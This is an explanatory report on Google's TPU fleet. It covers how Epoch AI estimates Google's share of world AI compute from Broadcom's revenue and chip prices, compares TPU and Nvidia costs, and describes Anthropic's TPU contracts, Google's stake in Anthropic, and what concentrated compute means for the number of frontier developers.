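# Google's TPU fleet and the concentration of frontier AI compute

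## What the TPU fleet is and how its size is estimated

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs to train and run AI models. Google has designed TPUs since 2015 and owned millions of them by the end of 2025. It also buys chips from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Counting both, Google is the largest owner of AI compute, the computing power of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, puts Google's share at roughly 25% of the world total in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimated the number largely from the accounts of Google's suppliers.

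The 25% is a share of ownership, and a chip's owner and user are often different companies. Google rents out part of its fleet, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has long trained and run models on Google's TPUs. Besides the owner, a supplier or a government may be able to cut off access.

A TPU does little besides multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The usual alternative is the graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, which was originally designed to draw images and still carries circuitry for that. Leaving this circuitry out gives a TPU three to five times the performance of a GPU made with the same manufacturing process, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌TPU加速崛起* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The article relies on the founder of a chip company, and the figure is probably too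 high. Even a smaller gain is valuable to Google because it does so much of this arithmetic. Search, Ads, YouTube and every generation of its Gemini models run on TPUs, according to Ibarra, Quilici and Shan's *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026).

Google designs the high-level architecture of its TPUs. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that into a physical design, manages supplies and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. In commercial terms, according to Epoch AI, Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom. This arrangement lets outsiders estimate the fleet's size, because Broadcom is a listed company and reports what it earns from AI chips. Google now also works with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a *Commercial Times* report that Broadcom and MediaTek are both reserving more manufacturing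 capacity to meet demand for TPUs.

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to measure computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that dominated AI work in 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip's maximum rated speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, by the same rating for the H100. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, 20,656 TPU v4i chips, an older version, amount to 1,440 H100e, or about fourteen chips per H100e. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* lists the seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood (TPU v7), at 4.6 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) against just under 2 for an H100, so one Ironwood is worth about 2.3 H100e. An H100e total can therefore be much lower or higher than the actual number of chips.

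At the end of 2025, Google owned computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s (H100e). TPUs accounted for almost 4 million, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, and Nvidia chips for the remaining million or so. Google's 25% share implies a world total of about 20 million H100e, of which all Chinese companies combined held just over 5%. Epoch AI's comparison of the four largest owners also ends in the fourth quarter of 2025. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, but these are far fewer than Google's, and counting them would lower Google's share only slightly.

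### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of chips

In its 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 2 November, Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was almost exactly $20 billion. This includes custom AI processors, which Broadcom calls XPUs and which include the TPU, and the networking chips that connect processors. Broadcom's managers said XPUs made up 65% of the total in one quarter of 2025, in line with the year before. Epoch AI applies that share to the whole year and estimates XPU revenue at about $13 billion.

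Broadcom has other XPU customers besides Google, and it does not disclose how much XPU revenue comes from each. Epoch starts from 2024, when the split was clearer. Broadcom's XPU revenue that year was $8 to 8.5 billion, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. Epoch then estimates the 2025 figure in two ways. Google's capital spending rose by roughly 75% that year, and if its TPU purchases rose at the same rate, they reached $12 to 13 billion. Alternatively, analysts put Google at around 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, which gives about $12 billion. Other analysts' models fall between $11 and 13 billion.

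The agreement is only partly reassuring, because any error in the 2024 figure would also affect the first method's result. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* lists three established XPU customers, believed to be Google, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Anything ByteDance bought in 2024 would have to be subtracted from Google's share.

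The next thing to find is the price of a chip. Neither company publishes one, so Epoch builds it up from the parts. It estimates the cost of the processor itself from TSMC's wafer prices, the size of the chip and the proportion that come out faulty. To that it adds the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, TSMC's charge for packaging the two together, and smaller items such as power delivery, assembly and testing. The total is what a TPU costs Broadcom. What Google pays depends on Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price that is left after production costs:

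price = cost / (1 − margin)

If an Ironwood chip costs $5,000 to make and the margin is 60%, Google would pay $5,000 / 0.4, or $12,500. The price would be $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, so a fixed budget would buy 43% more chips at a 50% margin than at 65%.

Epoch assumes that Broadcom earns a margin of 50 to 65% on custom AI chips, based on scattered remarks from the company and analysts. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said these chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75%. During 2025, Broadcom repeatedly said their margins were lower than that. The bank UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst later suggested 45 to 50%, Tan rejected the figure and compared AI margins to those of Broadcom's other semiconductors, which suggests 60 to 65%.

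The table gives the costs and prices that Epoch AI arrives at for each version of the chip.

| TPU version | First preview | Cost to make | Price to Google: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | early 2020 | $700–1,100 | $2,300 ($1,700–3,200) |
| v4 | May 2022 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 ($2,700–4,500) |
| v5e | August 2023 | $950–1,400 | $2,700 ($2,000–3,500) |
| v5p | December 2023 | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 ($5,000–7,600) |
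| v6e | October 2024 | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 ($3,400–5,000) |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 ($9,800–14,700) |

Because prices differ so much, the number of chips that $12 billion buys depends on which ones Broadcom was making, which Epoch calls the production mix. Epoch concluded from conversations with experts and trade reporting that Broadcom largely makes one TPU version at a time and switches to the next within a quarter or so, while Nvidia's generations overlap for much longer. However, cheaper chips for inference (running models) are made at the same time as larger chips for training. For 2025, Epoch assumes production was mostly v6e, with a steady flow of v5p and a first batch of Ironwood in the second half of the year.

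Epoch AI divides each quarter's spending by the average price for that quarter's mix of chips to estimate the number of chips, then multiplies the number of each version by its rated speed to get H100e. It repeats the calculation many times, drawing inputs at random from their plausible ranges, and reports the median and a 90% interval. The result is roughly 2 million TPUs a year in both 2024 and 2025. As a rough check, $12 billion divided by 2 million chips is $6,000 each, a believable average for a year of v6e and v5p with some Ironwood at the end.

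Google's Nvidia chips have to be estimated differently, because Nvidia does not disclose how much each customer buys. It does disclose that about half of its data centre revenue comes from the hyperscalers, the largest data centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle). Bloomberg analysts estimated that Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounted for 5.6% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. The research firm Omdia counted 169,000 Nvidia AI chips for Google in 2024, against 485,000 for Microsoft. Epoch AI estimated Google's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue at about 8% for 2024 and about 9% for 2025, and applied those shares to its estimate of Nvidia's chip sales outside China. It then raised the resulting chip count by 3 to 6%, because the biggest buyers pay less per chip.

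The 2025 share is partly extrapolated. Google might have bought fewer Nvidia chips as TPU production grew, although one industry analyst has claimed that a TPU shortage forced it to buy GPUs in bulk to fill its data centres. Epoch thinks reports of large orders mostly rule out a share of 5% or less. Even a 5% share would lower the estimate of Google's compute by no more than about half a million H100e, much less than the width of the TPU interval.

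### How far off the estimate could be

Google's share of the world total is about 22% at the low end of the TPU interval and about 27% at the high end, with everything else held fixed. This range covers only the uncertainties Epoch AI included in its model, and a revision has already changed the TPU estimate by more than that. In January 2026, Epoch revised the production mix after comments from experts, mainly by assuming faster switches to newer versions, and slightly lowered its margin assumptions. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their combined computing power by 36%. Dividing today's estimate of almost 4 million H100e by 1.36 gives about 2.9 million, which is below the bottom of the current interval. The production mix is the least certain part of the calculation, and it is based on what a small number of people told Epoch.

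Epoch made a larger error with Amazon, estimating that about 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips existed at the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed a count of just over 1.4 million, which meant Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. Epoch cut its figure in March. If the TPU estimate were too high by the same factor, Google would have about 18% of the world's AI compute.

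Nvidia is a closer comparison for the TPU estimate than Amazon's Trainium2, because Epoch AI also divides revenue by price for Nvidia. It estimated the Trainium2 number from satellite images of two data centre sites, statements by Amazon, and a guess at the share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weak evidence because Epoch had adjusted its Hopper prices with Huang's numbers in view. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% low. For TPUs, Epoch must also infer the customer split, the margin and the chip mix, and Google has released no count to check the result against. It seems reasonable to expect an error between 15% and the 80% for Trainium2.

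Price estimates from other sources partly corroborate Epoch's. One semiconductor research firm estimated $3,000 for v5e, $6,000 for v5p and $4,000 for v6e, all close to Epoch's medians. It estimated $8,000 for Ironwood, a third below Epoch's figure, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst $13,000. The disagreement over Ironwood has little effect on the 2025 total because few had shipped by then, but it matters considerably more for 2026.

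The unit is based on rated 8-bit speed, which leaves out how much memory a chip has, how quickly it can read that memory, and how well its software works. Epoch AI regards the conversion as most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the bottleneck. Inference depends more on memory. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A company with a quarter of the world's rated speed may therefore have more or less than a quarter of the world's capacity for AI work.

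Epoch AI's model counts TPUs that Broadcom has made and sold, but a chip may wait weeks or months for a building, power and cooling before it runs anything. Operating capacity at the end of 2025 was therefore somewhat below 5 million H100e, though Epoch AI cannot measure the delay for TPUs.

Google probably already had the most AI computing power in 2024, counting its Nvidia chips as well as its TPUs, as The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported. Epoch AI's estimate that year drew on the research firms TechInsights, which inferred TPU volumes from the revenue of Broadcom and memory makers, and SemiAnalysis, which reported in September that Google had "millions" of TPUs in data centres drawing over a gigawatt of power. Epoch converted the gigawatt into about 650,000 H100s by assuming that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPU v4,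 and published a figure of at least 600,000 H100e in TPUs. Most of the rise from there to almost 4 million is real growth, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the older one was a minimum and used 16-bit speed.

### TPU shipments in 2026

The end-of-2025 figure is quickly going out of date. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The newer chips are also faster, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 per chip. That is about half the TPU compute Google owned at the start of the year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the AI compute sold each quarter across the industry has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a larger TPU fleet does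 not by itself mean a larger share of the total.

SemiAnalysis (2025) reported "massive upward revisions" to 2026 TPU orders in August 2025, and Peddie records production forecasts for 2026 rising from about 2 million chips to about 4 million, followed by 5 million in 2027 and 7 million in 2028. These forecasts are rough. In November 2026, Seyfferth reported in *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen* (2026) that Google was expected to order about a million fewer TPU 8i, an eighth-generation chip, from Broadcom for 2027, a cut of one fifth. Google could move those orders to MediaTek, so total TPU production may not fall by as much. Broadcom's revenue, on which Epoch's method is based, may then cover a smaller share of TPU production than it used to.

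The mix of TPU versions in production is also getting harder to guess. Google's eighth generation has separate chips for training and inference, and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in a single year. A model based on one or two versions being produced at a time will need more inside information to stay accurate.

The larger change is in ownership. Through 2025 Epoch could credit every TPU to Google, because Google kept them all and rented some out. In 2026 Anthropic began buying TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimated how many from a remark by Tan about one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. An Ironwood draws 960 watts, or roughly 1,700 with the surrounding equipment, so a gigawatt supports about 600,000 chips. With more than 4 million TPUs forecast for the year, and allowing for error in both numbers, Epoch expected Anthropic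 to own 10 to 20% of 2026 production.

Wheatley reported in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) that by September Tan was hoping to speed up Ironwood deliveries to both Anthropic and Google. More buyers have since appeared. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) lists Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as TPU customers, though customers may be renting TPUs rather than buying them. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and Oracle will offer them through its own cloud.

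If Anthropic's share was 10 to 20% in the third quarter, it received between 200,000 and 400,000 of the 2 million H100 equivalents that Broadcom shipped. Broadcom has not published the actual share.

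## How designing its own chips changes Google's costs and its rivals' choices

Google pays less for AI compute than companies that buy from Nvidia, mainly because a smaller share of its spending includes a large supplier's margin. Broadcom earns a margin of 50 to 65% on the TPU itself. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, which means it charges roughly four times what its products cost to make. It earns a margin on most of the server: the GPUs, CPUs, switches, network cards, memory and cables.

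Suppose the parts of a server cost $100, including $60 for the AI chips. If Broadcom earns a 60% margin on the chips and Google gets everything else at cost, Google pays $150 for the chips and $190 in all. A buyer whose supplier earns a 75% margin on the whole server pays $400. The real gap is narrower, because other suppliers also earn margins and because electricity and buildings cost about the same whoever designed the chip. Nvidia's margin also covers its chip design, while Google funds its own design teams separately.

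Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated that Google's total cost of ownership (TCO), the full cost of owning and running a chip over its life, was about 44% lower for Ironwood than for Nvidia's GB200 server. Ironwood's rated speed is about 10% lower, so the saving per unit of rated speed is closer to 38%. Google adds a margin when it rents TPUs out, but outside customers' costs were still up to 30% lower than with the GB200 and about 41% lower than with its successor, the GB300. Anthropic's estimated price was $1.60 per chip per hour, at which Google would still earn more on the deal than most cloud companies earn from renting out Nvidia chips.

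A larger figure in the same article depends on a guess about how much of the chips' rated speed Anthropic reaches. No AI chip reaches its full rated speed in real work, and 30% is a common rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues assume that Anthropic reaches 40% on TPUs, which would make its useful computing 52% cheaper than on a GB300. They estimate that the two chips would cost the same for useful computing if Anthropic reached only 19% on TPUs. If it reached 30% on both chips, the saving would be about 37%.

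### Ironwood against Nvidia's Blackwell chips

In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first outside test of Ironwood on inference, comparing it with Nvidia's B200 and B300, both Blackwell chips. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, an openly available model, with 8-bit numbers and requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
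|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token, at that same heavy load | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |

At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood was 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. Ibarra and colleagues measured the speeds but modelled the hourly costs, which account for most of the advantage. Under the heaviest load, Ironwood processed only 5% more tokens than a B200 but 50% more per dollar, so the B200's modelled hourly cost is about 43% higher than Ironwood's. At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood's lead over the B200 would disappear if a buyer could get B200s for about a fifth less than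 modelled.

The testers were not fully independent of Google. Its engineers helped prepare the software, which took hundreds of hours, and Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to optimise. The choice of model matters more on a TPU than on a GPU. Ironwood multiplies matrices in blocks 256 numbers wide, and its compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, fills any unused width with zeros. Part of Meta's Llama 3 8B is only 128 wide, so it can use at most half of the multiplying circuits. The matching part of OpenAI's gpt-oss is 64 wide and can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's chips work in smaller blocks and lose little on such models.

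SemiAnalysis, which published both articles, sells its cost and shipment models to investors. It told its clients early that TPU sales would rise, and it has a commercial interest in that forecast looking right.

Nvidia's chips still do better in several setups. They can run models with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood's hardware doesn't support, though the lower precision reduces quality somewhat. The B200 was also cheaper at median response times of around 30 seconds. The most important exception is disaggregated serving, where one group of chips processes the prompts and another generates the answers. With this technique, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs, gave about 30% more performance per dollar at middling response times than Ironwood did without it. Google has used the technique internally for years but had not finished the version for customers. The test is therefore a poor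 guide to what Google pays to run Gemini, and it probably overstates how well Ironwood compares for an outside company with a well-tuned Nvidia system.

### What integration adds and where it stops

Google's cost advantage is one benefit of vertical integration, meaning control of several successive stages of production. Another is that Google can adjust the chip, the network between chips, the compiler and the Gemini models to suit each other, because it designs them all. Gemini's designers can choose layer sizes that fill Ironwood's 256-wide blocks, and chip designers can adapt TPUs as the models change. Until 2023 they built TPUs largely for the recommendation systems behind Search and Ads, which need less arithmetic for each piece of data they fetch than large language models do. After language models became the main workload, they doubled the rated speed from v5p to v6e on the same manufacturing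 process and a similar area of silicon.

The network is the most distinctive part. An Ironwood rack holds 64 chips, each linked directly to six neighbours. Optical switches, which redirect light with mirrors, can join 144 racks into a pod of 9,216 chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72. The switches can also route around a failed chip within seconds. A model too big for one server can spread over thousands of TPUs without relying on a slower network. But few jobs use a whole pod. Patel and colleagues found that Google supported groups of up to 2,048 chips in late 2025, and that the benefit of larger groups shrinks as they approach 8,000 chips because a failure becomes more likely.

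Outside customers get only part of the benefit of TPUs. Google kept its best TPU tools to itself for years, and Meta cancelled its TPU contracts in 2023 after its researchers struggled with the public software. Anthropic was better placed to use TPUs because it employs former Google compiler engineers. Google has since been building TorchTPU, which lets TPUs run programs written in PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use. It planned to release the software openly in October 2026.

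Google controls only part of the TPU supply chain. It depends on Broadcom for the physical design of most TPUs, and on TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory, who also supply Nvidia. Patel and colleagues thought Google's main bottleneck in late 2025 was electric power. Google also took up to three years to get from first talks to a master contract with new data centre companies. To get around this delay, it promised to pay the rent of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, if Fluidstack could not, and let Fluidstack deal with the building owners. Google still buys Nvidia chips, presumably in part because many of its cloud customers have software written for them.

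### From in-house chip to product

Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud since 2018, but it kept most of them for its own work until Anthropic became a very large customer. In October 2025 the two companies confirmed a deal for up to one million TPUs. According to Patel and colleagues, Broadcom would sell about 400,000 Ironwoods directly to Anthropic in finished racks for about $10 billion, and Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion in total. At $1.60 an hour, renting 600,000 chips costs $8.4 billion a year, so $42 billion would cover five years. The rent comes to $70,000 per chip, compared with $25,000 for each purchased chip, but it includes the building, the power and the staff.

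Fluidstack would install and maintain the purchased chips in data centres supplied by two cryptocurrency mining companies, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining. Google would own the rented TPUs, and Anthropic would use both the purchased and rented chips.

Later documents make the ownership less clear. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts attached to the filing. One is an equipment lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary pays Broadcom quarterly fees. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of those fees as interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Anthropic adds the interest, normally 9% a year, to what it owes. If Broadcom keeps legal title to the leased chips, then it legally owns some of the 2026 TPUs that Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own.

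In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an expanded arrangement with Google, an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity from 2027. Broadcom put the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. This adds to the 1 gigawatt due in 2026. At Ironwood's power draw, 3.5 gigawatts would run about 2 million chips, though the actual number will depend on how much power the newer chips draw. Broadcom also committed to supplying Google's future TPUs through 2031.

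The first version of Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed a commitment to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033. An amendment of 2 November raised the minimum to $121.3 billion, or about $16.5 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes this money even if it uses less capacity. The sum is about 14% of the $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure Anthropic has signed for. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is nearly as large, at $110 billion.

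Anthropic has also agreed to take more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, for an estimated $125 to $150 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Google is only one of the suppliers. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations because the cost depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. Adding the estimate to the $121.3 billion would therefore overstate what Anthropic is certain to pay Google.

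OpenAI's and Oracle's plans to use TPUs are less well documented than Anthropic's contracts. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* relied on one unnamed person in October 2026 and gave no price or quantity. Reuters (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* and attributed it to The Information. A Bloomberg story, published in the Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), described the plan as one of several ways OpenAI is trying to add computing power quickly. A few days later, LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reported that OpenAI had half-confirmed it would put TPUs in its data centres, following its partner Oracle. The article suggested that OpenAI wanted more computing time to resell and questioned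 whether this would be profitable.

### Whether TPUs weaken Nvidia's hold on prices

A developer that can run its models on TPUs has more bargaining power when it buys from Nvidia. Patel and colleagues go much further and write that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before installing any TPUs.

Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia protects its position with the leading developers by investing in them, because price cuts would reduce its margins and alarm its shareholders. The 30% figure appears to count this investment, rather than a lower chip price, as a discount. But Nvidia gets shares in return. If OpenAI buys $100 of chips and Nvidia pays it $30 for shares worth $30, OpenAI has raised money but saved nothing. It saves only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares or provides money that OpenAI could not have raised as cheaply elsewhere.

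It is also hard to know how much of the investment was a response to TPUs. Even without competition from TPUs, Nvidia would have reason to finance a customer that will spend the money on its chips. And if large developers did get 30% off, they would lose most of the price advantage of switching to TPUs, because Patel and colleagues estimate that an outside customer saves up to 30% compared with the GB200. Competition from TPUs may well have won OpenAI better terms, but the 30% discount figure is not good evidence of how much better.

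Nvidia's investments can also slow the spread of TPUs. Nvidia holds stakes in several newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe. According to Patel and colleagues, these companies have a strong incentive to avoid competing hardware because they want early access to Nvidia's next chips. That left much of the TPU hosting business to Fluidstack and former cryptocurrency miners, with Google guaranteeing the rent.

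### Google as supplier, shareholder and competitor

Google owns part of Anthropic, its largest TPU customer. Its stake was 13.4%, worth about $147 billion, when Anthropic debuted on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google had invested about $23 billion before the offering and put in roughly $10 billion more through a placement alongside it, in which Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC also bought shares.

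Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Google's contract also caps its stake at 14.99%, though Google can waive the cap. Any influence Google has is more likely to come through money and chips. In March, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, which it can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google's purchase alongside the offering probably reduced that sum by about half.

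Google, Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors, and Anthropic warned investors in a filing that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, picked out two risks from the filing. In a shortage, the suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also use what they learn about Anthropic's business and compute needs to compete with it. The three companies resell Claude too, and about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through their marketplaces between January and September 2026.

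The contracts give Anthropic limited protection against late delivery. It can cancel parts of its Microsoft agreement if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity. Zinner found no such right in the description of the Google agreement, which Anthropic can end only if Google commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The exhibits are heavily redacted, so the full contract may contain other remedies.

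Google would also lose money by withholding chips from Anthropic, because it would put at risk the value of its stake in the company and a customer that owes it at least $121.3 billion. So far Google has kept supplying Anthropic, and Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, by 2029. Google's incentive could change if compute became very scarce or if Gemini began losing a lot of business to Claude.

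Anthropic has tried to reduce the risk by spreading its work over several kinds of chip. Its software can assign jobs to TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, or GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic is also leasing capacity, for $125.2 billion over five years, in data centres that other companies will build and run for it. Google cannot reassign the TPUs in those data centres to Gemini, unlike those in its own cloud. But Anthropic would still depend on Google's designs and Broadcom's deliveries for the next generation of TPUs.

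Competition authorities have examined these ties but done little to change them. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, including Google's with Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its AI investments, then dropped the demand in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of new ones.

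The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. The European Commission similarly concluded that year that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. These decisions came before Anthropic's million-TPU deal and the spending commitments of 2026. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission when it opened its inquiry, said in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut that the investment stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

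## Whether concentrated compute means fewer frontier developers

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration does not directly limit the number of frontier developers, because a company can train leading models on rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. SpaceX has since bought xAI.

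Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, million H100e (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
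| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI owns very few chips but may have used more compute than Google DeepMind, whose parent company owns the most, though the uncertainty ranges overlap too much to be sure. OpenAI's figure is well supported, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in understating its competitor's compute. However, Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, which would suggest that the memo's figure was too high. Anthropic's cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could also explain its lower spending.

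The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of the 20 million sold worldwide. If chips take three months to install, only about 16 million were running, and the five used 38% of those. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest went to smaller language model developers, openly available models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics.

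### How Google divides its compute

On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said that Google Cloud would get just over half of Google's AI compute in 2026. Cloud rents only part of its share to outsiders, because it also runs Gemini for business customers. The rest of Google's compute serves Search, YouTube, advertising, Waymo's self-driving cars and DeepMind's research.

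Alphabet has not published DeepMind's share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that DeepMind and its models use about 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Epoch applies this to the chips that were running, which made up 3.42 million of Google's 4.98 million H100e. It estimates that DeepMind used 1.58 million H100e, about a third of Google's total.

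Epoch says that both percentages involve guesswork, and it gives a range of 32 to 67% for DeepMind's share of the running chips. Alphabet's accounts offer some support for a large share. They show about $17 billion in 2025 for a category that is mostly shared AI research, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also pays less for each chip. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, Epoch's 46% may be slightly low, because it also includes the chips that run Gemini for users.

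Google can fairly easily change how it divides compute among its own businesses and cloud customers. It mostly uses TPUs for its own work, so it can move capacity from one business to another. At a conference in March 2026, Ashkenazi said Google adds up the demand from each business and from cloud customers, estimates the return on each, and checks often whether to reallocate (Alphabet, 2026). By then, Cloud had ended several quarters in a row with more demand than it could supply.

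Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in an October 2026 interview that DeepMind's frontier research gets priority for compute, even at the expense of short-term cloud revenue. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that he did not say how much compute or revenue this involved. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* points out that Pichai was also responding to claims that Google had given up on frontier AI. SemiAnalysis had argued in August that Google Cloud had won the internal competition for chips. The two accounts are hard to compare without figures from Google, since research could have priority while Cloud still gets more than half of the total compute.

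### Why fewer companies might be able to compete

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Developing a model costs a lot up front, while serving each additional user costs comparatively little. A developer that spends $10 billion on research has to recover $1,000 from each of 10 million customers, or $100 from each of 100 million. The developer with more customers can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. The developer of a general model can also spread the cost across many markets, such as programming, law and customer service.

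Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers in 2025, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent the previous year. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and a new competitor would have to pay for both.

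Korinek and Vipra's later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), found fierce competition among the leading developers but warned of two ways it could end. The market could tip towards one company as its advantages accumulate, or a company that controls several stages of production could use one stage to disadvantage competitors at another. Google is well placed to do the latter because it supplies chips to developers whose models compete with Gemini.

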